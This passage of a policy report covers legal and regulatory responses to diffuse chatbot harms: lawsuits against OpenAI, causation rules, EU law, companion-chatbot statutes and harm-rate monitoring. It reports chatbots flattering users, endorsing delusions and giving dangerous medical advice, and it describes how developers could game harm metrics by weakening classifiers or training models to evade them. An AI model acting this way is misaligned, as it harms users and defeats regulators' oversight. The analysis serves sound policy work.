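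Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted rules for the whole industry.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states accuse OpenAI of selling a dangerous product and lying about it. These are not mainly product-liability cases, so the outcome may depend on whether judges and juries think the company told the truth. New Mexico made a similar case against Meta over the safety of its platforms for children, and a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties without the state having to prove which children Meta had harmed. New Mexico's law allows at most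 $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations.

Counting violations instead of victims suits diffuse harm well, but a deception claim depends on what the company told people. If a developer disclosed that its assistant tended to flatter users, the state would have a weaker case for deception even if the harm continued, and would then have to show that the practice was unfair.

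These suits also bind only the companies involved. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to new safety measures, but Levy notes that the measures did not apply to Meta's competitors. A company may run out of money. The maker of Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have asked the court to protect children and consumers if the business or its assets are sold, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

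California sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, following cybersecurity incidents. The case is closer to the risks SB 53 addresses than to flattery or bad advice.

### Why thousands of injured people could all lose

People who sue a company for an injury usually have to show that its product more likely than not caused that injury. If statistics are the only evidence, the attributable fraction has to be above 50%. With a relative risk of RR (the rate of injury with the product divided by the rate without it), the fraction is

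(RR − 1) / RR

The attributable fraction is above one half only if the product more than doubles the risk. In the earlier example, the model raised the rate of mental-health crises by 5%, so RR was 1.05 and the attributable fraction was 4.8%. If all 105,000 people who had a crisis that month sued, every one of them would lose, even though the model caused 5,000 of the crises.

The table shows what the developer would pay if each crisis cost $20,000, everyone affected sued, and nobody had evidence specific to their own case. Under proportional liability, the developer pays each person a share of their loss equal to the attributable fraction.

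| Increase in rate | Crises among users | Crises caused by the model | Attributable fraction | Payment under the usual rule | Payment under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | $0 | $100 million |
| 50% | 150,000 | 50,000 | 33% | $0 | $1 billion |
| 110% | 210,000 | 110,000 | 52% | $4.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

The usual rule requires claimants to show that a product more likely than not caused their harm, so liability depends on the fraction of cases among users that the product caused. If that fraction is one half or less, the rule gives the developer no financial reason to fix a fault, even one that causes 50,000 crises a month. If the fraction is just above one half, the developer must pay for every case, which is nearly twice the harm it caused. For Vioxx, the fivefold risk at high doses gives a fraction of 80%, but the doubled risk at standard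 doses gives exactly 50%, and a patient would need more than that.

Claimants can offer more than statistics. A chatbot transcript may show that someone stopped taking a medicine hours after the assistant told them to. A court could then find that this advice probably caused the harm, even if the average risk had barely risen. Someone whose café failed after an assistant praised the budget has much weaker evidence, because the transcript contains only a few compliments.

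Some courts ask whether a product was a "substantial factor" in an injury, a phrase that Florida also uses in its complaint. This test helps claimants when several causes together produced the harm, but they still need evidence that the chatbot was one of those causes. Gomez and colleagues found that this cannot be determined for single interactions.

### Sharing out the cost

Proportional liability would make the developer pay for the harm it caused, but it would compensate victims poorly. In the example with 5,000 extra crises, each claimant would receive about $952. About 95% of the money would go to people whose crises the model did not cause, and the people it harmed would recover less than 5% of their losses. Lawyers and medical experts could easily cost more than $952 per claim. The total would also depend on the attributable fraction, which is hard to estimate.

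US courts rarely divide damages this way when they don't know whether a product caused an illness. The closest common rule concerns medical negligence. If a doctor's mistake lowers a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 20%, many states allow compensation for the lost chance, even though the patient would probably have died without the mistake.

Market-share liability addresses uncertainty about which company caused a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but many could not identify the manufacturer of the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

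A chatbot user usually knows which company made the chatbot but not whether it caused the harm. Market-share liability might help someone who received the same wrong tax advice from several assistants and cannot remember which one they followed. However, courts have mostly limited the rule to nearly identical products, and AI assistants differ in how often they make a given mistake.

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many others with the same complaint. It is most useful when each loss is too small to justify a separate case. For example, if a million people each lost $20 because they missed a tax deduction, their combined claim would be $20 million. If every member received the same wrong answer, the court could decide once whether the developer had been careless.

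A class action does not make causation easier to prove. Some members may have ignored the answer or checked it with an accountant, and US courts seldom certify a class for damages if such individual questions dominate. Injury claims are especially difficult because medical histories differ. In federal court, every member who receives damages must also have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for inaccurate credit files only to the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses.

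Many users may be unable to join a class action. OpenAI's terms for US consumers have required most disputes to go to individual arbitration, and the Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms. These terms do not stop a state from suing.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which its complaint defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Public nuisance claims concern harm to the public as a whole, and the usual remedy is to remove the source of the harm. In California, local governments used public nuisance law against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million, and the governments did not have to identify which children each company's paint had poisoned. Other courts have been less receptive to such claims. For example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the state's nuisance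 law did not cover the marketing and sale of opioids.

### Lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths

Most of the private lawsuits concern severe cases. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing AI companies, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

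Other suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A court may not accept these claims.

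In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her case against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion-chatbot companies. Settlements compensate families, but they don't establish how a court would have ruled on causation.

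According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, OpenAI is likely to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT, which is in effect an argument about the baseline. Families can answer it with transcripts and evidence of how a person's condition changed, and their loss is large enough to justify years in court.

The suits could still reduce diffuse harm. If a developer makes its assistant less willing to endorse delusions because a family has sued, users with milder problems may benefit too. But the developer could instead add a narrow safeguard for conversations about suicide and leave everyday flattery unchanged.

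### Manipulation and systemic risk in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

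Parts of this wording suit diffuse harm. The harm can fall on a group, and the ban covers a system that distorts behaviour even if that was not its objective. A recital also refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time", though recitals only help courts interpret the law and create no duties themselves. The phrase concerns systems that exploit vulnerabilities, so it would apply most clearly to a chatbot that gradually made a lonely teenager dependent on it.

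However, the Act does not settle whether a slight harm to each of a million users amounts to significant harm to a group. The word "purposefully" is another obstacle, since training can produce flattery that nobody intended. The Act could still cover such flattery, because the European Commission recognises in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without its developer intending it. Even so, a regulator would have to show that the flattery was manipulative and not just poor advice.

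The code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that follow it to assess the risk of manipulation before releasing their most capable models, without waiting for harm to occur. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This definition fits a campaign that uses a model to mislead millions of voters, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that flatters everyone, because the assistant has no strategy or target. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

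The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes the broadest duties. Very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must assess systemic risks every year, including harm to public health, elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must also reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. None of these duties depends on an incident or a minimum number of injuries.

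However, the DSA was not written for chatbots. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and distributes it to the public, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers and usually shows them to one person. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the strictest duties apply only after the Commission formally designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

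These duties apply more easily to AI features inside a designated service. Google Search has been subject to them since 2023, so its risk assessments should cover AI Overviews. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Different duties could therefore apply to the same model depending on whether people use it inside a social network or in a separate app.

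A new EU directive on compensation for defective products covers software, including AI, and treats medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant must still show that a causal link is likely, and a 4.8% chance would not be enough.

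### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to a crisis service;
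- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed amount makes it worth suing over a small injury, and claimants do not have to put an exact value on it. They must still show that the violation injured them, so someone who received every required notice and then lost money on a plan the chatbot had praised would have no claim under this law.

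From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This is one of the few legal duties to publish a count instead of reporting incidents one by one. The figure will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more people were in distress, if more people used the chatbot, or if the operator got better at detecting distress. Operators do not have to report the number of users or conversations, which outsiders would need to calculate a rate.

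New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users of all ages that a companion chatbot is not human. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Mills adds that Connecticut has also passed a law, SB 5.

California's law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or productivity, as well as some video-game characters and voice assistants. It is less clear whether the law covers general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT may be covered because it remembers earlier conversations and many people confide in it, but a company could argue that its product is mainly a tool for work and information. A person may reveal the same distress to a homework helper as to a chatbot sold as a friend.

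California's law also protects adults less than children, since operators do not have to remind adults to take breaks. Neither California's law nor New York's limits ordinary flattery, political slant or factual errors about subjects such as tax and medicine. Judging by the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, reminding users that the chatbot is not human would probably do little about flattery.

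## Whether catastrophe rules should cover diffuse harm, and how

Consumer law and lawsuits leave much diffuse harm unaddressed, so legislators could try bringing it under the rules on catastrophic AI risk. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The total harm to be expected from a model is what matters.
2. Diffuse harms can exceed the totals at which catastrophe rules apply.
3. Other laws do not control these harms.
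4. The tools of catastrophe law (risk assessment before release, incident reports and published safety plans) would control them.

Li, Jiang and Liu defend a position close to the first half of this argument, that harms which build up through daily use deserve sustained attention alongside existential risks. They do not claim the two are equally severe. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to monitor such harms, but with different triggers from those in SB 53.

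### Testing the argument

Adding up trivial harms is controversial, but the case for covering diffuse harm can rest on grave outcomes alone, such as deaths spread across many users. A harder problem is that harms with equal expected totals can call for different rules. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as a fault that is certain to kill 1,000 people over a year. But the attack could overwhelm hospitals and would leave no time to learn from the first deaths, so a government could reasonably spend more on preventing it.

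Diffuse harms could easily reach SB 53's thresholds if the law added them up. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it would reach $1 billion in losses if it cost each user an average of 83 cents, and 50 deaths in a year if it caused one for every 24 million users. Nobody has shown that it does either. But almost any product with a billion users could reach such low per-user thresholds, even one that does far more good than harm, which weakens the argument for adding up diffuse harms.

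Other laws control some diffuse harms, but not all. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that he never meant it to cover every risk from AI, and that other bills deal with problems such as discrimination and scams. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 AI laws that 38 states passed in a single year, mostly on consumer protection and bias. State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*.

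Gaps remain, however. Mindy Nunez Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht University, says in Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health* that AI characters often escape safety checks because regulators do not classify them as products. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) notes that developers' safety work focuses on suicide and self-harm, partly because those harms are visible and can lead to lawsuits. The case for a new rule is therefore strongest for milder harms, which give nobody a reason to sue.

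*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends writing rules for a particular technology only if general laws are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. By that standard, a legislator might wait to see how the states' consumer protection cases against OpenAI turn out. But the paper acknowledges that general law may come too late once a technology is in wide use.

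The weakest premise is that the tools of catastrophe law would work. SB 53 requires companies to describe their safeguards but not to prove that they are effective, as Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds that the law sets no minimum standard for those safeguards and does not require a company to reduce a risk it has found. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly committee that analysed the bill. If California added flattery to the definition of catastrophic risk and changed nothing else, developers would have to write about it but could leave their assistants as they are.

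OpenAI's response to European rules suggests what might happen if catastrophe rules covered diffuse harm. The EU's code of practice covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI includes it as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the code and with SB 53. The document describes three levels of risk, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no levels for manipulation and calls the company's approach to it "exploratory". The code led OpenAI to address manipulation in its published plans, but not to set a way of measuring the risk or a limit on it.

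Even a weak duty might have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy. If the company had been required to publish an assessment of that risk, it would at least have had to do one.

### The case for a narrow definition

Companies' policies offer a principled reason for excluding diffuse harm from catastrophe rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta had earlier adopted four similar criteria, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Nobody can recall a virus after its release, so the safeguards must be in place beforehand. If a model reaches OpenAI's highest level of danger before suitable safeguards exist, the company's policy is to halt development. Halting development would be an extreme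 response to flattery, which a developer can reduce by retraining the model or restoring an older version. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days.

A broad definition could also distract people from the worst dangers. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If every large assistant met the threshold by causing many small losses, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive a constant stream of reports about bad tax advice, and its staff could overlook one about a stolen model.

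Rules on persuasion carry the greatest risk of political control. To enforce a limit on political slant, an official would have to decide which answers are neutral. A governor who disliked an assistant's account of immigration could call it manipulation, and the next governor could object to the opposite account. The developer might make its assistant avoid the subject even if no court imposed a fine. Officials already disagree about what counts as distortion. The FTC, for example, has warned companies against steering their models' outputs to comply with certain state AI laws.

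Compliance would also be hard to check. Outsiders can examine the wreckage of an explosion, but measuring how often a model flatters users requires a definition of flattery and a classifier that only the company can run on its users' conversations. Disputes over such figures could go to court. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* warns that a simple duty can grow into years of litigation, as it says happened with environmental rules that made it harder to build housing in California.

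A broader SB 53 might never have passed. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state AI laws of any kind would be too burdensome, according to Wharton. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what leading companies already did, Semafor reports. That argument would not support requiring measurements that no company was yet making.

### What a rollback does not undo

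Withdrawing a model prevents further harm but does not reverse the harm it has already done. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a 2026 review by Chung and colleagues of 36 cases reported in the media, in which chatbot users developed delusions, went to hospital or killed themselves. Some of these outcomes followed less than 48 hours of use, others weeks or months. OpenAI restored the old version of its model about five days after releasing its sycophantic update. That would have been too slow to prevent the fastest cases if chatbots caused them, which media reports cannot establish.

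A developer also has to notice a fault before it can withdraw the model. In the earlier example, a model causes 5,000 extra mental-health crises a month. If its developer discovers the fault after a year and fixes it in two days, the model will have caused about 60,000 crises, almost all of them before the fix began.

Critics made a similar point when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the "instantaneous or irremediable" test was the only technical reason he could find for this. He also argued that a company should track risks long before they become serious. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

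Companies may also be slow to withdraw a product that people like. Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that no maker of companion chatbots can act safely on its own, because it would lose users to more engaging rivals. She proposes a power to recall dangerous products, which would hold every company to the same minimum standard. OpenAI's voluntary rollback shows that companies sometimes act despite competition, but that fault was notorious, and a mild fault that users enjoy would put the company under much less pressure.

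These replies show that diffuse harm needs attention before and after a model's release, but not that it belongs in the definition of catastrophe. A separate rule could avoid several of the objections. Reports under it could go to a different office, so they would not compete with warnings about weapons, and a company would not have to stop a release while it measured a mild fault. The rule could also set limits only for harms that do not depend on a political viewpoint, such as encouraging self-harm, and require developers to publish tests of political slant without requiring them to meet a target.

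### Grouping incidents with the same cause

The smallest change would be to let regulators count related incidents together. EU financial firms already do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of computer systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), smaller incidents count as one major incident if they:

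- happen at least twice within six months;
- have the same apparent root cause;
- together meet the criteria for a major incident.

All but the smallest firms must look for such groups every month. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds. These include more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 10% of all clients, a duration over 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and costs above €100,000.

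Suppose a bank with 2 million clients has three brief failures of its payment system in six months, all in one country and all caused by the same faulty software. Each affects 40,000 different clients and costs the bank €40,000, so none passes a threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them as one major incident.

Legislators could add a similar clause to SB 53, replacing "a single incident" with a group of incidents that share a root cause. If they also widened the list of conduct the law covers, 51 deaths in separate households could count together. Gomez and colleagues suggest sorting root causes into technical faults, model capabilities and the context of use, with a different time window for each.

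Grouping requires incidents, so it would suit severe cases, which relatives or doctors may report, but not millions of flattering replies that nobody complains about. The thresholds would also need to change, since 100,000 people is less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, more than 100,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania every week, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them.

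DORA also counts costs to the firm, including any compensation it pays. An AI developer may lose nothing when a user's business fails, so an AI rule would have to count the user's loss instead. A European Union (2024) cybersecurity regulation groups incidents outside finance by nearly the same test, but the combined incidents must reach a financial-loss threshold, which would exclude most psychological harm.

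### Setting a limit on the rate of harm

For harms that never produce an incident, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances. They borrow the idea from finance, where firms compare their fraud losses with the usual level and raise the alarm when losses go beyond a preset amount. Their proposal has three steps:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies are comparable.
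2. Developers measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Someone sets the limits, which could apply to a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a fixed level.

The order matters because nobody can recognise an unusual rate without comparable measurements of the usual one. A fixed threshold is also necessary, because an assistant that has flattered people at the same rate since its launch would never trigger a threshold based only on change.

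Take the share of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having severe potential to distort users' beliefs, which was 0.076%. Suppose a regulator uses this as the baseline and sets a limit of 0.1%, and the developer classifies a random sample of 1.5 million conversations each month. The standard error, which measures how far the sample's rate typically strays from the true one by chance, is

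√(0.00076 × 0.99924 / 1,500,000) ≈ 0.0000225

or about 0.002 percentage points. The limit is 0.024 points above the baseline, more than ten times as far. The developer would expect 1,140 severe conversations in its sample, give or take 34, and would have to find more than 1,500 to exceed the limit.

| Conversations sampled | Severe cases expected at the baseline | Cases allowed | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of exceeding the limit with no real increase |
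|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 1,140 | 1,500 | 0.002 | Practically none |
| 150,000 | 114 | 150 | 0.007 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 15,000 | 11 | 15 | 0.023 | About 1 in 9 |

For a large developer, then, random variation is not an obstacle, and the definition of what counts matters much more. If the regulator instead counted only the 0.048% of conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and kept the limit at 0.1%, the rate could double without exceeding the limit.

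A small change in the classifier's error rate can also push the reported rate over the limit. Suppose the classifier's current version wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless conversations and a new version wrongly flags 0.04%. The reported rate would rise from 0.076% to about 0.106%, although the assistant had not changed.

The rate can also rise because people start to confide more in the assistant. A regulator could allow for this by calculating the rate for each subject, such as health or relationships, and combining the results in fixed proportions. The rate could still rise if people bring harder problems within each subject, so a breach should lead to an investigation with a deadline, not an automatic fine.

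A limit on the rate of harm per use does not limit total harm, so a regulator that wanted to keep the total from growing would have to lower the permitted rate as use increased.

### Who sets the limit, and how companies could game it

If no public body sets limits, developers will in effect choose their own baselines, as Gomez and colleagues warn. A developer whose assistant was already very sycophantic could then treat that poor record as normal. But a regulator that set a limit before it had good data might choose one that was impossible to meet or made no difference. One middle course would be to follow the Bank of England's rules, which require banks to set their own tolerances for disruption to important services. AI developers could likewise propose limits and explain them, and a regulator could reject any that were too lax.

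Setting any limit requires judging which harms matter. Gomez and colleagues note that threshold-based rules favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage. They also suggest giving more weight to harm to vulnerable people, because a reply that is harmless to most adults may be dangerous for a child or someone with psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of distress, so a regulator could set stricter limits for those groups.

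A company could meet its target without making anyone safer. If it adopted a classifier that caught half as many harmful conversations, the true rate could double while the reported rate stayed the same. It could train the assistant to avoid the wording the classifier detects. It could also make the assistant refuse to discuss relationships, which would lower the rate but might send lonely users to a less safe product.

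Independent checks would make this harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, on how tobacco companies distorted public understanding of the evidence against them. The report concludes that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. Auditors could test a classifier with invented conversations and keep some of them secret so that the company could not prepare for them. A company that changed its classifier could run the old and new versions on the same sample to show how much of any change in the rate came from the classifier.

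Fining companies for a high rate of harm also gives them a reason not to look for it. Aviation investigators examine near misses under a no-blame principle, which encourages people to report them. An AI law could similarly reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that hide a breach, stop measuring or fail to act on what they find.

### Monitoring modelled on drug safety

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring a medicine after it goes on sale. They collect reports of suspected side effects from patients and doctors, who don't have to prove that the drug caused the problem. Regulators can then order further studies, require new warnings or take the drug off the market.

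Several researchers want something similar for chatbots. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a central platform, based on the UK's Yellow Card scheme for drugs, where users, teachers and therapists could report new risks. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register that is also open to family members, and for independent trials large enough to detect harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends adverse event reporting as a first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation, and cites the US systems for vaccines, aircraft and vehicle defects as precedents.

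Relatives and therapists could report false beliefs that users do not recognise in themselves. But reports are less useful when the outcome is common, as with the heart attacks linked to Vioxx. A therapist may see nothing unusual in a crisis that a chatbot helped to cause.

The duty would therefore have to include active research. A law could require the largest developers to name, before each release, the outcomes they will monitor, publish the rates of those outcomes for each version of a model, and follow a sample of users who agree to share their medical records. *Alignment Plausibility* finds that systematic monitoring of psychological outcomes beyond acute, extreme risks is rare. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) supports extending monitoring to people's health, but warns that separate organisations hold the data and that combining them raises privacy problems.

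The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill's ingredients stay the same for years, but a developer may change its model several times before a long study ends. Drug makers also need permission to sell a new medicine, which gives regulators leverage that no US agency has over chatbot developers. A duty to monitor would need its own penalties, and a regulator would need the power to order a fix or a recall.

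Even OpenAI, which excludes persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, accepts part of this approach. It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that many manipulation risks are better addressed by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. OpenAI and its critics disagree less about whether to monitor than about who should see the results and what a company must do about them. This approach would also leave SB 53's definition unchanged, because companies would have to measure harms even if nobody had classified them as catastrophic.

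### The cost to small developers

Monitoring could be a heavy burden for a small company. Even if it could afford the staff, it might have too few conversations to measure a rare fault. With a sample of 15,000 conversations, it would exceed the limit in the example by chance about once every nine months. SB 53 avoids much of this problem through its $500 million revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million while narrowing the bill.

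The law's other test, the amount of computing used to train a model, is less suitable for diffuse harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a study of more than 200 AI incidents, found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. A simple model with 100 million users can spread a mistake further than a highly capable one with 10,000. The number of users would therefore be a better test, and the EU already uses it for very large online platforms.

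A test based only on the number of users would miss some dangerous products, since a companion app with half a million lonely customers may do more harm than a much larger homework helper. Small developers could have cheaper duties, such as accepting complaints and passing serious ones to a public register. Many of them build on a larger company's model, and that company could check the model for faults. But it could not find every problem, because the small developer's instructions may make the chatbot flatter people. The supplier of a downloadable model also never sees the conversations.
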